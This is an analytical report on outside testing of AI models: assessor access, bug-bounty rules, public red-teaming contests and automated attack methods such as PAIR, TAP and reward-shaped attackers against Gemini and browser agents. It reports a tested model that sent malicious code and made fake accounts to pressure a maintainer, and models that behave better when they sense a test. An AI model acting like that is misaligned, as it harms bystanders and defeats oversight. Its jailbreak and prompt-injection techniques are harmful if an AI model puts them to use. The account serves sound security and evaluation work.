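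The most serious restrictions concern publication. OpenAI's sample contracts from 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research, and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it allowed several critical organisations to publish. But an assessor who needs the developer's approval to publish is not fully independent, even if the developer uses that power fairly.

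The newer agreements are better. Apollo and Transluce can disclose that restrictions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. But Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models, even though fear of what such models might do inside the company is one of the main arguments for embedding assessors. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

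OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before the company fixes it, but it would be much harder to justify if it kept a finding about deception from the public until after a launch.

METR published its first results from Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

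An embedded assessor is useful mostly because it sees non-public information, so a right to redact any such information is very broad, even if Anthropic uses that right carefully. Readers learned what METR concluded but could not check most of the reasoning. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis of evidence they are not allowed to see.

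Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI could automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR disagreed with the company publicly, so its review was probably not meant only to flatter Anthropic.

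Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people for the job. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which may help with staffing.

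Gyges is most convincing about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it. METR can find vulnerabilities and publish criticism, as it has done, but it cannot stop Anthropic from releasing or using a model. Even an assessor with no social ties to the company would have this problem, and only a law or a regulator could solve it.

### Government testers and legal duties

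The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models for their governments. Both have examined OpenAI's systems, including its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits this work with concrete improvements but does not list them. It also calls on assessors to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities and how they checked the results. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a good result means the model is safe or the test was weak.

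Government testers do not depend on developers for their income and are better placed than a private firm to know what hostile states can do, but they may still depend on a company's goodwill to see a model before release. In the US, the White House finished a framework in August 2026 for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order signed on 2 June had set the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the tests take place before wide release and that no company has to take part. The tests cover hacking ability, so a model could do well on them and still give dangerous medical advice or discriminate against job applicants.

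A government request can influence developers even when compliance is voluntary. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners first, at the Trump administration's request. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) describes this as a sign that Washington wants to review such models before they are widely released. Companies have good reasons to avoid displeasing the government, but an informal request gives the public no standard for judging whether the testing was adequate.

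The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to manage those risks. One way they can show compliance is by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

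In the US, some states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. They must also publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.

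An audit of this kind checks whether a company has done what it was supposed to do, while a red team tries to make the system fail. A company could follow a weak plan perfectly and pass the audit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red teaming. The scores cover written promises, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse. But vague promises are a particular problem in California, where it would be hard to fine a company for skipping outside testing that it promised only "as appropriate".

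### When a test endangers outsiders

Independent testers can cause harm themselves. In July 2026, the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

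Testers turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they may give it internet access because a real attacker would have it. But together, these two settings gave a capable model the means to attack strangers. Google's human red teamers work under a rule against attacking other companies' systems, but testers cannot count on a model to follow such a rule. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often.

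Testers therefore need technical barriers as well as instructions, and someone who can stop a test while it is running. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed that barriers can fail too. A sandbox like Google's is safer than the live internet, but a model that detects the sandbox may behave better than it would outside. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested.

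## Public competitions, bug bounties and uninvited researchers

Bug bounties and public competitions are open to anyone who accepts the published rules, whereas an external assessor needs the developer's invitation. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. A public competition is similar but runs for a limited time, with chosen targets and a prize fund. Both attract people a developer would probably never think of hiring. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on one contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

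### The rules of an open test

Anthropic published detailed bug bounty rules in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. The rules cover the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic pays nothing for phishing, physical break-ins, attacks that need an insider or attempts to overload its servers.

To earn a reward, a tester has to send a working demonstration of the flaw and steps Anthropic can repeat. The company may close a report written by an AI or an automated scanner if the flaw is theoretical or a false alarm. Testers must go no further than they need to prove the flaw exists. They may not download or keep any data, and must report any they saw by accident.

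Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. A report that leads only to a new warning in the company's documentation may earn $100. The company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. The researcher may not tell anyone else about the flaw until Anthropic gives written permission.

Microsoft has similar rules for Zero Day Quest, its hacking contest. It also forbids contestants to use other people's passwords, even ones that have already leaked, or to extract training data or model weights. Anyone who accidentally accesses data without authorisation must stop, tell the company and delete the data.

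These restrictions protect customers and staff but also limit what a company can learn from a bounty. A criminal might well start with a phishing email or a leaked password. A company that went a year without a serious bounty report would still know little about how exposed it was to either, and would have to hire a red team to find out.

### How rewards steer the search

Microsoft offered up to $5 million in total for research on cloud and AI security through its Zero Day Quest. During an open round from August to October 2025, it added 50% to its usual awards for critical flaws and certain high-impact scenarios. The highest-earning researchers could win a place at an invitation-only event in spring 2026.

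A bonus of this size can change which flaws are worth looking for. Suppose a minor flaw pays $1,000 and takes ten hours to find, while a critical one pays $10,000 and takes 120 hours. The minor flaw pays $100 an hour and the critical one about $83. With the bonus, the critical flaw pays $125 an hour, so a researcher working for money would switch to looking for critical flaws.

This is sensible if the company has chosen the right scenarios, but testers will tend to neglect whatever falls outside them. Paying only for the first report also encourages researchers to work fast and keep half-finished ideas to themselves, although two of them together might have found a more serious flaw.

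### DEF CON 2023

The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 was mostly content testing. Humane Intelligence, one of its organisers, later reported that 2,244 people had held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or produce misinformation. The organisers did not tell participants whose model they were attacking.

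The exercise showed that a large crowd with mixed skills could quickly find failures in leading models. It did not show which model was safest, because participants chose their own challenges and differed greatly in ability. The time limit also favoured quick tricks over the slow, multi-turn approach that a determined user might take. The exercise also did not measure how often ordinary users would encounter such failures.

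Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise public red-teaming events in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, based on 26 interviews and their observation of three events. They object that the public can test only systems that companies have already built and has no direct say in systems still under development. They ask whether the public is being protected or is "a resource being used". However, they credit the events with teaching people how these models fail.

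The criticism is fair but limited. Someone who spends an hour showing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice has no say in whether the company should offer medical advice at all. But even an earlier contest could hardly settle that question, because skill at breaking a chatbot is a poor reason to give someone more say in its purpose.

### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, this time targeting AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, for instance by getting an agent to disclose private data or make a forbidden financial transaction.

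Only about one attempt in 30 worked, but participants could keep trying. When Zou and colleagues collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack successfully.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a competition offering $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Contestants tried to hijack agents through indirect prompt injections in places such as web pages and forum posts. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

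Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in the first Arena competition, in 2024, could usually jailbreak even the most resistant models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's chat channel still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members interested. The new Arena therefore includes exercises for beginners, and the best performers may be invited to do paid or private work on real systems.

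Contestants attack agents inside closed simulated environments. A person has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The rule is sensible because models under test have attacked strangers' systems. The public Arena uses only models with their safeguards switched on. Gray Swan sometimes tests models without safeguards in private contests, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. The public therefore sees how well the safeguards hold up, but may learn much less about what the models could do without them.

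### Which bounties pay for content failures

The main bounties at the large developers are for security flaws, although some companies have separate programmes for particular content failures.

| Company | What the bounty pays for | Treatment of content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays up to $30,000 for flaws such as an attack that makes an assistant leak data or take a harmful action | Excluded; Google asks users to report them through the product's feedback tools |
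| Microsoft | Security flaws in Copilot, cloud services and other products | Zero Day Quest is a security contest |
| OpenAI | Security flaws, with a maximum award of $100,000 since March 2025 | The security bounty excludes jailbreaks; a separate biology bounty in 2025 offered $25,000 for one that met a set test, and a safety bounty followed in 2026 for some kinds of misuse |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | The main bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements, and researchers can email them to a separate address; invited testers could earn up to $25,000 for certain jailbreaks in 2025 |

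Ordinary bounty rules work poorly for content failures. Anthropic's rules require steps that reproduce the flaw, but a model may give a harmful answer once and then refuse the same request 20 times. The rule against paying twice for the same cause is also hard to apply. If 300 people get a chatbot to insult a nationality with 300 slightly different stories, the company has to decide whether they found one flaw or 300. It can't settle this by reading the model's code, and paying for every report would mostly encourage people to write more stories.

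Severity is also hard to judge. Reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 crowd study often disagreed even about whether an attack had succeeded, so a company that paid bounties based on the severity of an insult would have to handle many appeals.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided these difficulties by asking only for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests, and by setting the questions in advance. In OpenAI's biology bounty, the method had to get the model to answer all ten questions. Testers could tell when they had won, and small variations on an old trick were not worth much. This approach works for a few severe harms that a company can describe beforehand. It would be little help to someone who notices that an image generator always draws secretaries as women, the kind of fault outsiders are well placed to find.

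A failure that a bug bounty excludes can still have serious consequences. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon researchers were behind a jailbreak of Anthropic's newest models that June. The main bounty would not have paid for that jailbreak, but the US government responded to it with export restrictions, and Anthropic blocked public access to the models.

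### Safe harbour and disclosure

Testing someone else's system without permission may be illegal and often breaks the terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Anthropic's version promises not to take legal action, but doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic also decides, "in our sole determination", whether a researcher acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrasses the company has to trust it to judge fairly.

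Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the owner privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* gives the customary limit as 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on a slow owner, but it can expose users if the repair needs more time. In 2015 Google published a Microsoft flaw before Microsoft had fixed it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

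Anthropic's bounty rules set no such deadline. The company supports researchers' right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing, and researchers must wait for its written confirmation. This seems too favourable to the company. A company that never replied could keep a flaw secret, because a researcher who gave up waiting would break the rules and risk losing the safe harbour.

Researchers who report a problem uninvited may get no reply. *Anthropic Is Warning About Future Cyber Risks* (Konrad, 2026) describes a warning from the security start-up LayerX that anyone could turn Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into an attack tool. LayerX said that Anthropic never responded. Such warnings are also hard to classify because they concern misuse of a product more than a break-in. Anthropic has since merged a separate disclosure programme into its bounty, so researchers have one fewer place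 to report security flaws, but reports about model behaviour still go to a separate address.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system in which researchers follow common rules of engagement and report flaws on a standard form. It calls on developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not just security flaws, and to legally protect the people who report them. It also calls for a way to share each report with everyone the flaw affects, since a jailbreak found in one company's model may also work on its competitors' models.

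Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some problems that a security bounty would reject, and HackerOne now offers companies a safe harbour for AI research. But a researcher who finds an ordinary content failure still has to work out which form to use at each company, and usually isn't paid for reporting it.

Passing on reports may be the hardest part to organise. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI assistants interact with other computer systems, and many companies have built software around it. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in such software. The article does not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Five of the flaws were public and had fixes. Alt Security had reported dozens more privately,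 and many of these had not yet been fixed.

The case shows that private reporting can leave users exposed without their knowing it. Whether publicity gets flaws fixed is less clear, because careful researchers wait for a fix before they publish, and so the fix may come first.

### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. Chowdhary reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) that the agents got in through sales, human resources and IT software from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

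Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of systems but said it never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to an outside product. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

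Most of these claims are compatible. Cathedral could have failed for days against Anthropic's own software and then needed less than 12 hours to get in another way. Anthropic's monitoring could have detected some of the agents' activity and missed the rest.

The companies disagree more sharply about the rules. Anthropic complained that Cathedral did not fully follow the bounty rules or disclose everything it had done in Anthropic's systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research.

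Anthropic has a reasonable case if the rules it published in May still applied. Those rules prohibited testers from accessing the content of communications except by accident, and a tester can usually prove that a vulnerability exists without reading the data it exposes. Cathedral would have to explain why its agents needed to reach salaries, transcripts and Slack messages to do so. It might answer that an agent opens files before anyone knows what they contain, but whoever runs the agent can restrict what it opens, so "by accident" should not cover everything an agent does without specific instructions.

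It is harder to judge whether Cathedral had all the permission it needed. Anthropic can permit testing of its own systems, but the flaws were in other companies' software, so Cathedral might also have needed their permission. Cathedral says it notified those companies and has not named them. The rules also required researchers to get written confirmation before discussing a flaw with a third party. If Cathedral did not have this confirmation when the *Washington Post* saw its draft, it broke that rule, even if it had handled the data carefully.

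Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security. An unnamed Trump administration official sided with Cathedral and told the *Washington Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

No one has reported that Cathedral got near the model weights, so the official's inference goes too far if it is about stealing a model. But business records are also useful to spies. Salary details could help a foreign government choose an employee to bribe, and internal messages could help it choose projects to target. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that managing outside software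 is difficult for every company, and that Anthropic could have done better.

Both companies had commercial reasons to give accounts that favored them. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has contracts with at least three federal agencies and had raised $160 million from investors. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because the software suppliers' names and the specific flaws are not public. Anthropic also wrote the rules that Cathedral is accused of breaking, and those rules let Anthropic decide whether Cathedral keeps its legal protection.

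## Automated red teaming

People cannot attack every new version of a model by hand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's staff found the first successful injections against Gemini manually. But the model changed so often, and its answers varied so much, that hand-written attacks could not keep up, so they built programs to generate attacks.

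### Attacker, target and judge

An automated red team usually has three parts. The attacker writes inputs, the target is the system under attack, and the judge scores the target's response. For a given goal, such as getting a mail assistant to reveal a password, they work like this:

```
history = empty
repeat until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out:
    attack   = attacker(goal, history)
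    response = target(attack)
    score    = judge(goal, response)
    add attack, response and score to history
```

The attacker uses the history to revise its next attempt. It is often a language model without safety training, because an ordinary model might refuse to help. The judge may be another language model, or a few lines of code if success is easy to check, for instance by whether money has left a test account. The target can be a closed commercial product, since the basic loop needs only its replies.

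### Generating many tests and filtering them

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method, without the revision step. The researchers wanted to find questions that would make a DeepMind chatbot say something offensive. They gave a language model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, picked out the offensive replies.

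It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. Failures that rare would be very tedious for a person to find, but this hardly matters when a program reads the answers. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries. The program was therefore better than the people, who concentrated on provocation, at finding failures that an ordinary user might run into.

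Perez and colleagues looked for other harms by changing the opening text. They found that the chatbot sometimes gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own contact details. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely.

Generating and filtering works less well on a model that rarely fails. If one question in ten million caused a failure, 500,000 questions would probably cause none. Perez and colleagues tried to find failures more often by adding questions that had caused them to the question-generating model's prompt as examples, and by training that model on them. Both methods led to offensive replies more often, although the training also made the questions less varied.

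### Revising an attack

Another approach is to start with one attack and keep improving it. A well-known example is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). One language model writes a jailbreak, then revises it using the target's refusal and a judge's score. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR needs over 250 times fewer queries than GCG, the gradient-based method. PAIR also needs no specialised hardware. But it had limited success against some models with strong safety training, such as Llama 2 and the first two versions of Claude.

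PAIR follows a single line of revisions, so a bad early idea can waste most of the budget. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended it into a search called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of each attack it has kept.
2. A second model, the evaluator, discards the variations that seem unlikely to work.
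3. The target answers the remaining ones, and the evaluator scores its replies.
4. If none has succeeded, TAP keeps the highest-scoring attacks and starts again.

Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of the forbidden requests and used about 29 queries per request. The best earlier method succeeded on 60% and used about 38. Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of TAP to see which mattered. Without branching, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack used nearly twice as many queries.

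Pruning is probably most useful to an outsider who pays for each query or risks a ban after too many suspicious ones. A developer testing its own model has less reason to limit its queries and may prefer to send the doubtful variations too, in case the evaluator is wrong about them.

### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

PAIR and TAP start from scratch for each goal. Reinforcement learning instead updates the attacker's weights after each round, making it more likely to produce attacks like those that scored well. The attacker can then apply what it has learned to new goals.

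Perez and colleagues tried this too. Their trained attacker got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the original question-writer. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training had led the attacker to ask about little else.

Training an automated attacker only for success pushes it towards repeating its most reliable attack, even though a developer would learn more from seeing a variety. Suppose attack A works 90% of the time, attack B works 60% of the time, and each success earns a reward of 1. An attacker that always uses A earns an average of 0.9 per attempt, while one that alternates earns 0.75. A thousand attempts with A would produce about 900 successes but reveal only one weakness.

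Perez and colleagues slowed the collapse in variety by penalising the attacker for moving too far from the model it started as. A weaker penalty produced more successful attacks but less variety. The penalty did not reward the attacker for finding anything new.

### OpenAI's novelty reward

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that rewards variety directly and separates choosing what to attack from carrying out the attack.

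First, a language model produces a large, varied list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing set of harmful requests. It pairs each goal with a criterion for the judge. For example, if the goal is to make an assistant tell its user to exercise every day, the judge checks whether the reply urges daily exercise. The list doesn't need to include working attacks, because the attacker has to find those.

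The attacker then receives a goal and a simple sample attack. After each attempt, it has to write a different attack on the same goal. It makes five attempts per goal in training. The reward for each attempt is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_novelty × R_length

R_success is the judge's estimate of whether the attack worked. R_example is higher when the attack resembles the sample, which helps keep attacks on different goals apart. R_length penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look different by adding irrelevant text. Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from earning a high reward by doing well on one and ignoring the rest.

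The novelty term compares the current attempt, number T, with the earlier attempts on the same goal:

R_novelty = 1 − max sim(s_t, s_T), for all t < T

Here s is a list of numbers representing an attack's style, and sim measures how similar two such lists are. R_example applies only to the first attempt. The novelty term applies only from the second attempt onwards, because the first has no earlier attempt to compare with.

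In the example with attacks A and B, suppose the attacker has already used A. Ignoring the other terms, repeating A would now earn 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0. If B's similarity to A is 0.3, B would earn 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, making it the better choice even though it is less reliable.

Beutel and colleagues measure style because attacks on different subjects can use the same trick. For example, their attacker had generated requests for satirical opinion pieces about several crimes. They measure style by subtracting the part of each attack's representation that reflects its goal and comparing what is left.

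They tested the method with an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo as the target. These are the results for jailbreaks, where a diversity of 0 means that the attacks are identical:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one sample attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success and brevity only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with goals and samples, but no novelty term | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
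| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method recovered much of the variety with a moderate drop in success rate, though its results differed considerably between training runs. These success rates counted any attack whose reply was flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier, whether or not the reply met the assigned goal. Judged by the goals, the attackers trained with a novelty term succeeded only about 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the version without it. The attacker had mostly learned to get something objectionable out of the target, often regardless of the assigned goal.

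Prompt injections gave a clearer result because the judge's question about the goal was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. Prompt injection seems the better use of the method, because a general classifier can recognise hate speech but cannot determine whether the user wanted a link in a summary.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks can encourage diversity at first but lose their effect as training continues. Diversity scores can also be misleading. When Beutel and colleagues tested an earlier method with a similar reward, its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their seemingly high diversity score.

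### Google's attacks on Gemini

Google tests whether an attacker can steal private information through Gemini's tools. In one scenario, a user mentions their passport number to Gemini and then asks for a summary of their last email. The email comes from an attacker and contains hidden instructions, which Shi and colleagues call a trigger. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls its email function and sends the correct number to the attacker's address.

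The attacker does not know the passport number or the rest of the conversation. The aim is therefore to find one trigger x that works across as many conversations as possible:

maximise E[S(u, d, x)]

E is the average over users' requests u and private data d, and S is 1 if the data reaches the attacker and 0 otherwise. Google wrote 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario, developed triggers on some and measured their success on others. This test is demanding, but it matches the threat that worries Google most, in which an attacker sends the same email to many people.

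Google used four methods to produce triggers:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes a trigger, Gemini returns the probability that it would make the forbidden call, and another model suggests improvements.
- Beam search starts with a blunt request and adds random pieces of text, keeping those that raise the probability.
- Google's version of TAP sees only Gemini's replies and measures how many edits would turn each reply into the desired function call.
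- Linear generation rewrites successful triggers for new situations, and can produce thousands of them. Google used it mainly to create training data.

The change to TAP solved the problem of scoring failed attacks. A jailbreak can partly work, so a judge can score it on a scale, but Gemini either sends the passport number or does not. With only "failed" as feedback, the attacker would have little to guide its search. Shi and colleagues first tried a language model as judge, but it had trouble ranking near misses, such as an email sent to the right address with a placeholder instead of the passport number.

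At least one method found a trigger that worked in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario on an undefended Gemini 2.0. Producing a highly successful trigger cost less than $10. Long password-reset codes were harder to steal than passport numbers, probably because Gemini had to copy about 65 characters correctly.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind and ran the search again. The table shows the success rate of the best trigger for stealing a passport number:

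| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but an attacker would not choose a method at random, and the success rate of TAP against the calendar function barely fell. The training had covered the email function but not the calendar function, which may explain some of the difference between the two.

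Testing with old attacks alone would have made the new model look much more secure. Google also tried 1,799 prompts containing triggers developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on the old model but only 18% on the new one. The defence had learned to resist those triggers, but an adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing how the defence responds, could still find others.

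Google tested eight added defences against adaptive and fixed versions of three attack methods. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations, but in the other eight the fixed version, which used triggers developed on an undefended model, worked better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search for triggers misleading feedback without making the model much safer. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the more successful one.

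These percentages don't measure the risk to someone using Gemini, because Google attacked the model without the product's other protections and assumed that Gemini would always retrieve the malicious message. The tests also covered only text and a single forbidden function call. An attacker might combine several calls, and some defences that did well here could then fail.

### Browser agents

A browser agent reads many more untrusted sources than a mail assistant. Google calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to such agents, and warns that injected instructions can appear in user reviews as well as on malicious sites. Blocking a list of dangerous websites is therefore an incomplete defence, because an attacker can post a review on a legitimate shop's page.

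Google extended its automated testing to the agent in Chrome. According to SecurityWeek, its systems generate malicious websites inside a sandbox and try them on the agent. Google prioritizes attacks through advertisements and user-posted content, and those that could leak login details or make unwanted payments. Google Cloud describes the testing as continuous, which suits a product whose model, tools and protections can change separately.

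OpenAI does similar work on the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that uses reinforcement learning to find exploits before criminals do. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

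This goes well beyond the single function call in Google's published Gemini tests. A long task gives the attacker more places to intervene, but it also makes learning harder, because it is hard to tell from one success or failure at the end which of 100 steps mattered. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the attacker learns "from its own successes and failures". But OpenAI said in the same announcement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, Fortune (2025) reported.

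Some newer attackers are agents themselves. *MUZZLE* uses several specialised agents to red team web agents. The attackers look for promising places to attack, adapt their injections to what the target is doing, and test each attack from start to finish in a sandboxed web environment. Agents can also invent attack algorithms, as in *Claudini*, or do some of the work of a traditional security red team, as Cathedral's agents did.

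### PyRIT and the people who use it

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is an open-source tool that helps human red teamers automate parts of their work. It includes sets of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt in another form, attack methods such as PAIR and TAP, and programs for scoring replies. A tester might notice that a chatbot behaves oddly when a request mixes two languages, then use PyRIT to try hundreds of requests that do the same.

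Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving Microsoft's team from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation. PyRIT also helps the team repeat a prompt enough times to estimate how often it causes a failure. *PyRIT* (2024), the paper that introduced the framework in detail, reports that the team had used it to test systems including Microsoft's Copilots and Phi-3 models.

It makes sense for people to decide which harm matters and notice when something unexpected happens, while the program does the repetitive work. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement and protect testers' well-being without losing their expertise. It compares red teaming to content moderation, where companies also tried to automate disturbing work.

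### People against machines

Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether automated or manual attacks work better. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, human contestants did better than the automated search.

Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with security puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a chatbot guards a secret that the user has to extract. Everyone had the same 30 puzzles, but users chose which to try, how long to continue and whether to write a program. The study counted a success whenever a user solved a puzzle, however many attempts it took.

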